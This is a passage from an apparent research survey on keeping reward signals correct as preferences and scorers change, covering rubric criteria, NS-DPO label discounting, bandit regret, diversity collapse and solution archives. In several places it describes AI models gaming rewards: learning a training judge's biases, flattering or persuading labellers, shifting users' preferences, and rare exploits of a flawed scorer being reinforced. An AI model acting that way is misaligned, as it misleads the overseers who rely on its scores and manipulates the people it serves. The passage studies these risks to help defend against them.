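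Comparing a policy's responses also can't reveal what all of them lack, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction that eight medical answers all ignore. Even if the rubric writer thinks of the interaction and adds a criterion for it, all eight answers fail, so their scores have a standard deviation of zero and DR Tulu's program deletes the criterion after a single step. RARE keeps criteria that every response fails, because they may describe a real need, but someone still has to write them first.

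One option is to base the criteria on outside information. Shao and colleagues tested this by training a model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. Rubrics based on a web search led to an average score of 56.7, about a point higher than the 55.6 from rubrics that a language model wrote from memory. A single general rubric led to 54.8, compared with 54.7 before this training.

Another option is to keep some base criteria fixed, as DR Tulu and EvoRubric do. The main comparisons for both methods include fixed criteria on each side, so they test what the new criteria add, but not how much protection the fixed ones provide. Removing the base criteria partway through a run and measuring quality independently would test that. Fixed criteria also saturate like any others. Once saturated, they still penalise the model if it starts violating them again, but they can't show which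 of two compliant answers is better.

A rubric writer and a related model that grades the results may also share a bias. If both like ornate prose, the reward and the test score can rise while readers see no improvement. Shao and colleagues found that, across their runs, the highest training reward didn't always go with the best benchmark results, and they suggest that policies may have learned the training judge's preferences. When they replaced both GPT models with the small model from which the policy started, training still raised the average from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The gains therefore don't depend on a stronger judge, but the models may still share a bias.

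Outside evaluation is the best-supported reply. RACE's benchmarks have known answers, and EvoRubric's final grader comes from a different company than its training judge. For RARE, Tian and colleagues also had five computer science doctoral students compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script. Three students rated each pair. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with flaw-targeting criteria in 38 pairs and the script from the model trained with fixed criteria in 13, with nine ties or split votes. Counting each of those nine as half a win, the flaw-targeting method was preferred 70.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's judgments also favored that method for every video type. These checks cover the version with a separate rubric for each request. The paired test of the shared rubric used GPT-5.4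 as its only judge.

Better final scores don't show that revision removes wrong criteria. A direct test would deliberately add a wrong criterion, such as the bonus for self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues used to study detectors. It would record whether the rubric writer notices and corrects the criterion, and use human labels on the policy's responses before and after each revision to measure whether the reward gap had narrowed. A method that chooses criteria by how much their scores vary across responses could easily fail this test by keeping the self-praise bonus, since those scores vary most when half the responses contain self-praise.

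## How much weight old labels deserve when preferences change

A correct label can become wrong when people's standards change. In the earlier example, people come to expect answers to cite their sources, so a year-old label that favoured an answer without sources may now train the model towards the opposite of what people want. Giving old labels less weight reduces the damage but also throws away information. Whether the newest label is the right one depends on why people's judgements changed.

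### Changed minds and noisy answers

People's preferences may change because they learn something or their circumstances change. If developers want to serve people's current preferences, recent labels count as correct, and old labels help only where the old and new preferences agree.

Someone who answers the same question differently a week later may not have changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers to these repeated pairs differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the pair. People were least consistent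 when each patient had several advantages over the other.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions. Some people came to rely on fewer features, which could reflect either tiredness or a clearer view of what mattered to them. Earlier labels deserve more weight if people grew tired, and later labels do if their views became clearer. If answers vary at random, all labels deserve equal weight and discounting some of them wastes data.

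For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, predictors trained on one session became less accurate on later choices in three of four tests. Preference data can therefore become outdated within two weeks, at least for some people. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, so professionals might be more consistent.

A later judgement can also be better informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that labels collected during a conversation favour immediate approval, and may mislead when a response has delayed consequences. Someone who has followed advice knows how it turned out, so their later judgement deserves more weight than their first.

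### Criteria that take shape during grading

Raters may also start grading before they know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use a tool that turns human grades into automatic checks. In the standard task, a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the developers graded its outputs as good or bad.

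Grading outputs changed developers' criteria in two ways, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

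When a rater's criteria change during grading, the early labels follow a definition that the rater has since abandoned. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess outputs after they update their criteria, much as teachers regrade work after changing a marking scheme. Discounting labels by age is a poor substitute because the first and last grades may be only minutes apart.

The new criteria need checking too. Moving from "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to fit what the model produces. In the second case, changes in the policy during training would change the standard used to judge it. Raters could guard against this by also grading good answers from other sources. The study was small and its sessions lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show how common criteria drift is or whether criteria would settle with more time, though Shankar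 and colleagues doubt that they would.

### Preferences that the system influences

A trained system can also change the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and rates each one −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates each one +100. If every recommendation counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total score for showing him conspiracy theories is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third onward.

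Discounting old labels would make this worse by gradually removing Bob's original objection from the training data and leaving the approval that the system itself produced. The reward gap wouldn't reveal the problem, because it shrinks when people's standards move toward the scorer, just as it does when the scorer improves.

Relying only on the earliest labels has a different flaw. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when labelling began, the system would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining the reward model periodically might not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same each time. They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts:

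| Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| What the person's would have been without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system little to do |
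| The person's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person's, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible version's, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

They place standard human-feedback training of language models near the second rule, because labellers judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore earn better ratings by persuading or flattering them. None of the eight rules avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution, and choosing among them is partly a moral question that more labels can't settle.

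Developers can check whether the system itself has changed users' preferences, for instance by comparing labels from regular users with labels from similar people who have rarely used it. If only the regular users have come to prefer flattery, their newer labels are a poor reason to discard the older ones.

### Weighting labels by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with the simplest case, in which preferences change and the current ones are the target. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), adds a weight to the loss used in DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Suppose that at time t a labeller preferred response y₁ to response y₂. DPO treats the following quantity as the difference between their scores:

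h = β log( π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂) / π₀(y₂) )

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the weight on the KL penalty. The NS-DPO loss is

loss = − the sum, over all labels, of γ^(T − t − 1) × log( 1 / (1 + exp(−h)) )

The newest labels come from period T − 1, where T is the present, and have a weight of 1. Each additional period of age multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Developers can weight a reward model's training loss the same way by replacing h with the difference between the model's scores for the two responses.

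With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a label that is 20 periods old has a weight of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. If every period has the same number of labels, the weights over a long history add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 periods' worth of current labels. If people reverse their preference in period 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preference, so training without the discount mostly learns the old one. The discount raises the new labels' share of the total weight to 65%.

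Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much expected reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features that describe a response, and B limits how far the true preference parameters move in total. For a fixed B, halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods that assume an unchanging reward need only four times as many.

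The proof applies to policies that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, with limits on the size of both features and weights. It also assumes that one set of weights describes the best policy in each period, that the reference model's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature, and that every period has a minimum number of labels. Finally, the proof sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), so developers have to know B, which they wouldn't know in advance with real labels. In the researchers' synthetic test, d is 8, T is about 100 and B is about 3.1, which gives γ = 0.94.

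### Tests with constructed drift

In the synthetic test, preferences stayed the same for 33 periods, changed gradually for 33 and then stayed the same again. NS-DPO predicted current preferences correctly more than 80% of the time for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worse. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent labels, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO if it covered the last 33 periods. A 10-period window learned more slowly, and windows that reached back into the period of change lost accuracy.

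The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. To test gradual change, they used survey answers that shifted over 100 periods from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped DPO.

To simulate sudden change, the NS-DPO experiments used one reward model to label the data up to a certain period and another from then on. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points. It had no advantage when at most 70% of the labels changed.

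The researchers constructed all of this drift, so they knew what had changed and when. In tests where the reward switched from helpfulness to safety, they even used the switch date to set γ. They measured only whether the model ranked pairs correctly, which doesn't show that it wrote better responses.

The kidney allocation choices studied by Keswani and colleagues are closer to real use because the same people answered at different times. The researchers mention NS-DPO as a possible remedy but don't test it. They argue that reweighting suits real changes of preference, while random answers call for training methods that tolerate noise, and that developers need to know which of the two is present in their data.

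### What forgetting costs

A short memory makes an estimate noisier, while a long one makes it out of date. Suppose 100 people a week say whether they prefer answers with sources, opinion is near an even split, and the developer averages the most recent weeks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of this average as an estimate of current opinion:

| Weeks of labels used | If opinion is steady | If support rises one point a week |
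|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

A four-week average is best when support is rising, but when opinion is steady, its error is more than twice that of a 20-week average. Discounting old labels also increases error when preferences are steady. With γ = 0.95, 100 periods of labels give an estimate about as precise as 39 equally weighted periods, so the typical error is 1.6 times as large as with equal weights. NS-DPO nevertheless matched ordinary DPO in a test without drift. After discounting, the test's roughly 10,000 labels gave about as much precision as 3,900 equally weighted ones, which may have been enough.

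### The price of a changing world

Mathematicians have studied this trade-off in multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. The learner's dynamic regret is how much less reward it earns over T rounds than it would by always choosing the best option at that moment. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) lets the average rewards change in any way, as long as the total change stays within a budget V. The total is found by taking the largest change in any option's average reward in each round and adding these up.

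They prove that the smallest regret any strategy can guarantee in the worst case is about

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

up to a constant and a factor that grows slowly with K. If rewards never change, regret need grow only as the square root of T. With two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 3, the formula gives 843, compared with √(2 × 10,000) = 141 when nothing changes (leaving out constants). Eight times as much change doubles the regret. If change continues at a constant rate, the regret grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round never shrinks.

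The formula can be derived by considering a strategy that restarts every Δ rounds. Relearning after each restart adds about √(KΔ) regret, or T√(K/Δ) over the whole run. Outdated information adds about ΔV. The two are equal when Δ = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), which is 281 rounds in this example. Restarting more often reduces reliance on outdated information but requires more relearning.

The exact rates don't carry over to preference labels, because labellers can judge any pair that developers show them. But the same choice of how to forget remains:

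| Method | Treatment of old labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Weight shrinks steadily with age | Loses precision even when nothing changes |
| Sliding window | Full weight up to a set age, then none | A window of the wrong length |
| Restart after an alarm | Full weight until a detector reports a change, then none | False alarms, and slow changes that trigger no alarm |

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) analyses discounting, sliding windows and restarts on a fixed schedule. If the learner knows the average amount of change per round, windows and scheduled restarts keep losses growing at the slowest possible rate, and discounting comes close. The speed of forgetting therefore matters more than the method. Restarting when a detector signals a change avoids choosing a speed in advance, but setting the detector's threshold involves a similar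 trade-off. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves for a simple family of problems that guaranteeing smaller losses when nothing changes means larger worst-case losses when one option improves.

### When to keep every label

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping the preference data from every round, but the same gold model labelled all four rounds, so the older labels were as correct as the new ones. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the case for discounting old labels when preferences change. NS-DPO was tested in that setting, where the correct label for the same kind of response changes over time.

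Developers can find out which problem they have by asking people to relabel a sample of their old pairs, as with ageing anchor labels. To measure noise, they also need the same people to label some new pairs twice on the same day, as in the kidney study. Suppose people reverse 15% of their same-day labels and 30% of their labels from a year ago. With 200 pairs in each group, that difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the reversals are mostly about sources, developers can relabel or discount those pairs and keep the rest at full weight.

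## Restoring diversity so that training can follow a change

A retrained reward model, a revised rubric or a better set of labels can correct the reward, but the policy still learns only from its own responses. If earlier training has left it generating nearly the same kind of answer every time, the corrected reward has few alternatives to reinforce. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse".

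Suppose a corrected reward favours plain answers over the padded ones that the policy now writes. If each answer has a probability p of being plain, the chance that a group of n answers contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability of a plain answer | Groups of 8 with at least one | Groups of 32 with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |

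Detecting the change does not alter these figures. In a training step with 256 prompts and eight answers each, about 86 groups would contain a plain answer if each answer had a 0.05 probability of being plain, but only about two would at 0.001. The policy could still recover, because a lone plain answer gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65 if the other seven all receive the same lower score. But recovery would be slow and depend on a few lucky samples.

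Taking more samples is practical for moderately rare responses, but very rare ones have to become more likely first. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) uses almost the same calculation to choose the group size for agents, language models that complete tasks by running code over many turns. It recommends at least ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) samples per group to get a useful comparison in a share τ of groups, where p is the probability of the response. For τ = 80%, that is 32 samples at p = 0.05 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

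### Mutation, newcomers and restarts

Evolutionary algorithms have the same difficulty. On a fixed objective they are supposed to converge, so the population clusters around the best solution found. Nguyen and colleagues explain that if the objective then changes in a region where the population has no members, the algorithm can't respond effectively. Some remedies add diversity after a detector signals a change, and others maintain it all the time.

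Cobb's hypermutation, from 1990, needs an alarm. Mutation makes random changes to a solution, normally at a low rate. When the average score of the best solutions falls, the algorithm multiplies that rate by a set factor. The right factor depends on how far the best solution has moved. Suppose solutions are strings of 20 binary digits and mutation flips each digit independently. The table gives the chance that one mutation lands exactly on the new best solution:

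| Mutation rate | New best differs in 1 digit | New best differs in 4 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 53 | 1 in 364,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 347 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,049,000 | 1 in 1,049,000 |

Raising the rate from 5% to 20% makes the longer jump 16 times as likely and the shorter one less than a sixth as likely. At 50%, every string is equally likely, so the search is completely random.

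Cobb's alarm also fails to go off when a better solution appears elsewhere but the current ones keep their scores. Because no scores fall, the mutation rate stays low. The same could happen in language-model training if developers add a rubric criterion that earns extra credit but that no current response meets.

Grefenstette's random immigrants method (1992) adds random solutions to the population in every generation, so it doesn't need to detect a change. If each generation adds 20 random solutions and the new best region covers 1% of the space, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Over 15 generations, the chance is 95%. A solution that lands there must also score well enough to survive, and landing there becomes much less likely as the number of variables grows. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each variable covers 1% of the space with two variables,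 but only 10⁻³⁰ of it with 30.

A full restart replaces the whole population with random solutions. The table adds restarts to Nguyen and colleagues' assessment of the other two methods:

| Method | Needs an alarm | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermutation | Yes | Frequent changes of small or medium size | Hard to choose the right amount of mutation |
| Newcomers in every generation | No | Large or rare changes | Slows the search even when nothing changes |
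| Full restart | Yes | Changes that make old solutions useless | A false alarm throws away all progress |

Newcomers can also be placed deliberately, as in Morrison's sentinel placement, which spreads a set of solutions throughout the space so that some are near any new optimum. According to Nguyen and colleagues, experiments suggest that this method can do better than random newcomers or hypermutation when changes are large and chaotic.

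### Mutation rates when the optimum keeps moving

Adjusting the mutation rate during a run doesn't always help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Impact of Mutation Rate on the Computation Time of Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization* that on some changing problems, no schedule of mutation rates does significantly better than a well-chosen fixed rate.

In one model of a changing objective, solutions are strings of n binary digits, and one string is best. At every step, each digit of the best string flips with probability σ, so the target drifts at random. The simplest algorithm keeps one solution, makes one mutated copy, scores both on the current objective and keeps the better one. Another version makes many copies at each step.

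If σ grows faster than log n/n² as the problem gets larger, the single-copy algorithm can't find the target efficiently with any schedule of mutation rates, as long as the rate stays slightly below one. With many copies, the corresponding threshold is log n/n. For 1,000 digits, ignoring constants, one digit of the target flips about every 145 steps at the first threshold, and about seven flip every step at the second. Trying many alternatives at once can therefore help follow a target that moves too fast for one-at-a-time search.

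The proofs concern a target that moves continually and at random. Hypermutation might still help when a single large change follows a long quiet period, which is what an operator would face after a developer replaces a judge. A good fixed rate also depends on the problem, so someone still has to find it.

### When added diversity did not help

Hasani Shoreh, Hermoza Aragons and Neumann (2020), in *Using Neural Networks and Diversifying Differential Evolution for Dynamic Optimisation*, compared several of these methods on objectives that changed 100 times per run. They used differential evolution, which takes one member of the population and adds a scaled difference between two others:

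new solution = a + F × (b − c)

This algorithm relies heavily on diversity because the differences between members set the size of its steps. With F = 0.5, two members 0.01 apart produce a step of 0.005, while a member and a newcomer 4 units apart produce a step of 2.

Each population had 20 solutions with 30 variables. After a detected change, the newcomer method replaced seven solutions with random ones. Grefenstette had added newcomers in every generation, but the researchers didn't, because that left too little time for the rest of the search. Their version of hypermutation took larger steps and also added random solutions. In a fourth method, crowding, each new solution competed with the existing ones most similar to it. The table gives the average error with 20 seconds between changes, on a simple bowl-shaped function (sphere) and a harder one with a curved valley (Rosenbrock). The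 scale differs between columns.

| Method | Small changes, sphere | Small changes, Rosenbrock | Drastic changes, sphere | Drastic changes, Rosenbrock (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 105 | 4,256 | 1,323 |
| Newcomers | 0.5 | 446 | 74 | 23 |
| Hypermutation | 1.4 | 1,555 | 69 | 20 |
| Restart | 2.2 | 2,762 | 54 | 16 |
| Crowding | 35.2 | 24,211 | 589 | 152 |

After drastic changes, every method reduced the error considerably, and restarting worked best. After small changes on the Rosenbrock function, every method increased the error, and restarting made it 26 times as large. The old population was already close to the new optimum, so replacing it destroyed useful information. But newcomers helped after the same small changes on the sphere, so the size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether they help.

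Results also depend on how much time the algorithm has to adapt. On a third function, with many local optima, newcomers halved the error after small changes when the algorithm had 20 seconds, but nearly tripled it when the algorithm had only one. Crowding did badly partly because calculating distances between solutions used up search time.

Hasani Shoreh and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the next optimum from previous ones. In one test, the optimum moved steadily for half the run and then stopped. On the function with many local optima, the average error was 12 with newcomers alone and 51 with the predictor added, because the network had learned a trend that no longer held. Developers who expect a standard to keep moving in one direction run a similar risk.

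### How reinforcement learning narrows a policy

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces diversity collapse to two biases that favour correct answers that were already common. Its analysis uses the penalised objective from the first section, whose best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). Training gives sampled correct responses a reward of 1 and treats all other responses as having a reward of 0, including correct ones it never sampled.

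Suppose a model writes a common correct solution 20% of the time, a rare correct one 1% of the time and wrong ones 79% of the time. Let a reward of 1 multiply a response's weight by 10 before rescaling:

| Response | Before training | After, if training sampled both correct solutions | After, if it sampled only the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 20% | 69% | 71% |
| Rare correct | 1% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
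| Wrong | 79% | 27% | 28% |

In the middle column, both correct solutions gain in proportion to their original probability, so the common one gains 49 percentage points and the rare one gains 2.5. Gai and colleagues call this reinforcement bias. In the last column, the rare solution loses more than half its probability, although it is correct, because it wasn't sampled. They call this selection bias. Eight samples would include the common solution 83% of the time and the rare one 8% of the time. After one such loss, the rare solution's chance of being sampled falls to 3%, so later rounds are likely to reduce its probability further.

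This happens even with a perfect verifier, so a policy can be rewarded accurately throughout a run and still end up badly prepared for a change.

The loss of diversity can also spread to questions that the policy has not solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the answers produced during a training run with the same number of samples from the starting model. The run solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer of them. It also produced fewer distinct answers to questions it had never solved. A group in which every answer is wrong has no effect on the update, so the narrowing must have come from training on other questions. If developers later add new kinds of prompt, the policy may produce few distinct answers to those as well.

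### Rewarding unusual correct answers

Gai and colleagues' remedy, differential smoothing, adjusts the GRPO advantage A according to how likely the policy was to write the response:

correct response: A − γₚ log π(y)

incorrect response: A + γₙ log π(y)

Log-probabilities are negative, so the first line is a bonus that grows as a correct response becomes rarer. With γₚ = 0.03, a correct response gets an extra 0.6 if its log-probability is −20 and 1.2 if it is −40. The second line penalises rare errors more than common ones. With γₙ = 0.01, the same log-probabilities lower the advantage by 0.2 and 0.4. The method makes correct responses more varied without encouraging more varied mistakes.

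The researchers tested it on mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On the mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher.

A comparison with the untrained model shows more directly what training loses. The table gives the change in pass@k, in percentage points:

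| Samples per problem | Ordinary GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved more problems than the model trained with ordinary GRPO. Differential smoothing avoided that loss, though it had no advantage with 64 attempts. The experiment measures how many solutions the policy can still reach. Because the reward stayed the same throughout training, the experiment doesn't measure how quickly the policy would adopt a solution that a new reward favoured.

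### Counting final answers

A model can write a solution to a mathematics problem in many ways, but there are relatively few plausible final answers. In Song and colleagues' data, the starting model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples. A program can therefore count how often each answer has appeared and reward the rare ones.

They first tried an upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus, a standard tool for multi-armed bandits. If an answer has appeared N times for a question during the run, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N. This helped the policy solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. A second version subtracts a constant from 1/√N. If the constant is 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times get a bonus and those seen more than four times get a penalty.

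Another method, Batch, penalises repetition only within the current group of responses. Suppose eight responses give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. Each 12 matches four others, so its penalty is 4/8. The penalty is 1/8 for each 15 and zero for the 20. The program multiplies these penalties by a small coefficient, 0.1 for the Llama model, before adding them to the advantage.

The table gives pass@32 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the MATH dataset and averaged over three runs:

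| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.5% | 39.5% |
| UCB | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| UCB minus a constant | 47.3% | 41.7% |
| Batch | 46.7% | 42.6% |

Batch lost 4.1 points by the end of training, compared with 7.0 for GRPO, so it slowed the decline without stopping it. The verifier stayed fixed here too.

Another measurement by Song and colleagues suggests a limit on how much this would help after a change. Batch raised the average number of distinct answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions, but the number stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. If a change altered which responses to the solved questions were best, Batch would have kept few additional answers to choose from. Counting final answers also doesn't measure variety in style or method, so a policy could give eight different answers and still pad every response.

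### Entropy bonuses and the reference model

An older approach adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses:

entropy = −(the sum, over responses y, of π(y) log π(y))

For two possible responses, entropy is 0.69 if each has a 50% chance and 0.008 if one has a 99.9% chance. The bonus rewards variety whether or not the responses are good. Gai and colleagues measured its effect on four tasks and compared it with the average number of different correct solutions per problem:

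| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped on tasks with many correct solutions and hurt on those with few. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because extra variety on a problem with one solution mostly means extra mistakes. None of the rewards changed during training, so the table shows the bonus's effect under the current reward but not how much it would help if the reward changed.

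A KL penalty can also preserve variety, because it pulls the policy back toward a reference model that usually writes a wider range of responses. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with and without the penalty for 90 steps on the same 90 tasks, with a fixed reward and the starting model as a fixed reference. The two runs learned almost identically for the first half. After about step 70, entropy collapsed to 0.038 without the penalty, compared with 0.217 with it. The run with the penalty finished at 87.3% on development tasks, and the run without it at 81.6%. Each setting had only one run, but the timing is consistent with the penalty preserving variety, because by then the policy had mastered most tasks and few groups contained both successes and failures.

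Some developers update the reference model during training, as Ackermann and colleagues did at each stage. This lets the policy move further from its starting point but can make it harder to return.

Suppose the starting model writes plain answers 5% of the time and the current policy 0.1% of the time. A new reward favours plain answers by 3β, where β is the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The best policy then has the reference's odds of writing a plain answer multiplied by e³, or about 20. It writes plain answers 51% of the time if the reference is the starting model, but only 2% if the reference is the current policy. When a correction favours something that earlier training suppressed, developers would therefore do better to restore the old reference than to reset it to the narrowed policy. The policy still has to sample plain answers before it can learn to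 write more of them.

Wolf and colleagues reset the policy itself between rounds while the gold standard stayed fixed. Resetting the policy is the language-model counterpart of a full restart, with the advantage that the starting model already writes sensible text.

### Whether variety speeds up recovery

The evolutionary comparison measured performance after real changes in the objective, unlike the tests of differential smoothing, outcome-based exploration, entropy bonuses and Pu and colleagues' KL penalty. Those tests support the claim that a policy can keep more alternatives during training. Keeping them is necessary for recovery when the policy would otherwise stop producing the response that the new objective favours. The tests don't show how much faster the policy would recover.

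Some of these methods might even slow recovery. Song and colleagues suggest that repeating wrong answers hurts generalisation, since a fixed verifier has already definitively marked them wrong. After the verifier changes, those marks may be out of date, and the policy would need to retry old answers to get new ones. A UCB bonus discourages such retries because it depends on counts from the whole run. An answer that appeared 100 times before the change would earn a bonus of only 0.1, or a penalty of 0.4 if the program subtracts 0.5. Developers who use such counts would probably need to reset them after an alarm.

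Raising the sampling temperature is a simple counterpart to hypermutation because it makes unlikely responses more common. If temperature applied to whole responses, a setting of 2 would replace each probability with its square root and rescale. A plain answer's probability would rise from 0.1% to 3.1%, and 22% of groups of eight would contain at least one. Language models instead apply temperature to each token, which can also introduce errors throughout a long response. Gai and colleagues note that sampling at high temperature often lowers pass@1. Raising the temperature only temporarily after an alarm would limit this drop, but the training program would have to account for the difference between the sampling distribution and the policy it updates.

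Researchers could test directly whether diversity helps a policy adapt by training two policies under the same reward, one with a diversity method and one without, until they performed equally well. They would then switch both to a new reward and count how many responses each needed to reach a set level of quality. They would need several random seeds, because when a rare response first appears is largely luck. They would also need to vary how rare the newly favoured response was, and to compare both policies with one restarted from the base model. If the restarted policy caught up quickly, maintaining diversity throughout the original run might not be worthwhile.

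### More variety also finds more scorer errors

The calculation at the start of this section also applies to responses that exploit the scorer. If an exploit has a probability of 0.001, it appears in 0.8% of groups of eight. Raising its probability to 0.05 makes it appear in 34%, and each time it gets a high score, the update makes it more common. Training treats an overlooked good answer and a newly discovered exploit the same way, because both are rare and score well.

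Differential smoothing could make this worse if the scorer is flawed, because it gives a bonus to responses scored as correct, and a larger one to those that are rarer. With the settings above, an exploit with a log-probability of −40 would get twice the bonus of a good response at −20. Gai and colleagues trained on problems with checkable answers, which limits the risk. Judges and reward models make more mistakes, and because their scores are graded, developers would also have to choose a cut-off for what counts as correct.

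The policy can exploit the diversity bonus too. Song and colleagues worried that it might collect the bonus just by attaching unusual final answers to its reasoning, so they excluded the final answer from the policy update. The bonus could then influence only the reasoning that led to the answer.

More variety also complicates monitoring, because a burst of unusual responses could set off an outlier detector. Developers can prepare by increasing diversity only after they have corrected and checked the reward, and by having people label some of the rare responses that receive high scores. Random sampling would find few of these. If each response has a 0.001 probability of being one, a random sample of 200 would contain none 82% of the time.

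## Reusing good solutions from earlier in training

If a policy no longer writes the kind of answer that a corrected reward favours, developers may be able to reuse answers saved from earlier in training. A run produces a great many responses, and most training programs discard each one after a single update. Keeping them takes little storage, since a 500-token response is only a few kilobytes.

A program can store responses with their prompts, the scores they received, or whole checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters). A checkpoint takes far more space, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, but a model loaded from it can generate new responses to any prompt.

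A stored response never changes, but its score applies only to the version of the scorer that produced it. A program that stores a score therefore also needs to record the judge, prompt and rubric used.

### Memory in evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms have long kept stores of this kind, so that they can recover quickly if the objective returns to an earlier state. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two designs. In an implicit memory, each solution carries two versions of its parts, and the algorithm changes which version takes effect when the objective changes. An explicit memory is a separate archive, whose designer has to make several choices:

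| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| What to save | Good solutions, or information about them, such as the state of the objective or the probabilities that generated them |
| Which entry to replace | The oldest, the one that adds least to diversity, or the one that adds least to the score |
| When to save | Just after a change if the algorithm can tell, otherwise at regular intervals |
| When to recall | After a change, or at regular intervals |

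To keep an archive of good solutions from filling up with near-copies of one solution, an algorithm can find the two most similar entries and replace the one with the lower score. When the algorithm retrieves saved solutions, it usually evaluates them again on the current objective and replaces the worst members of the population with the best of them. Saving the probabilities that generated good solutions is like saving a checkpoint, because both can produce new solutions.

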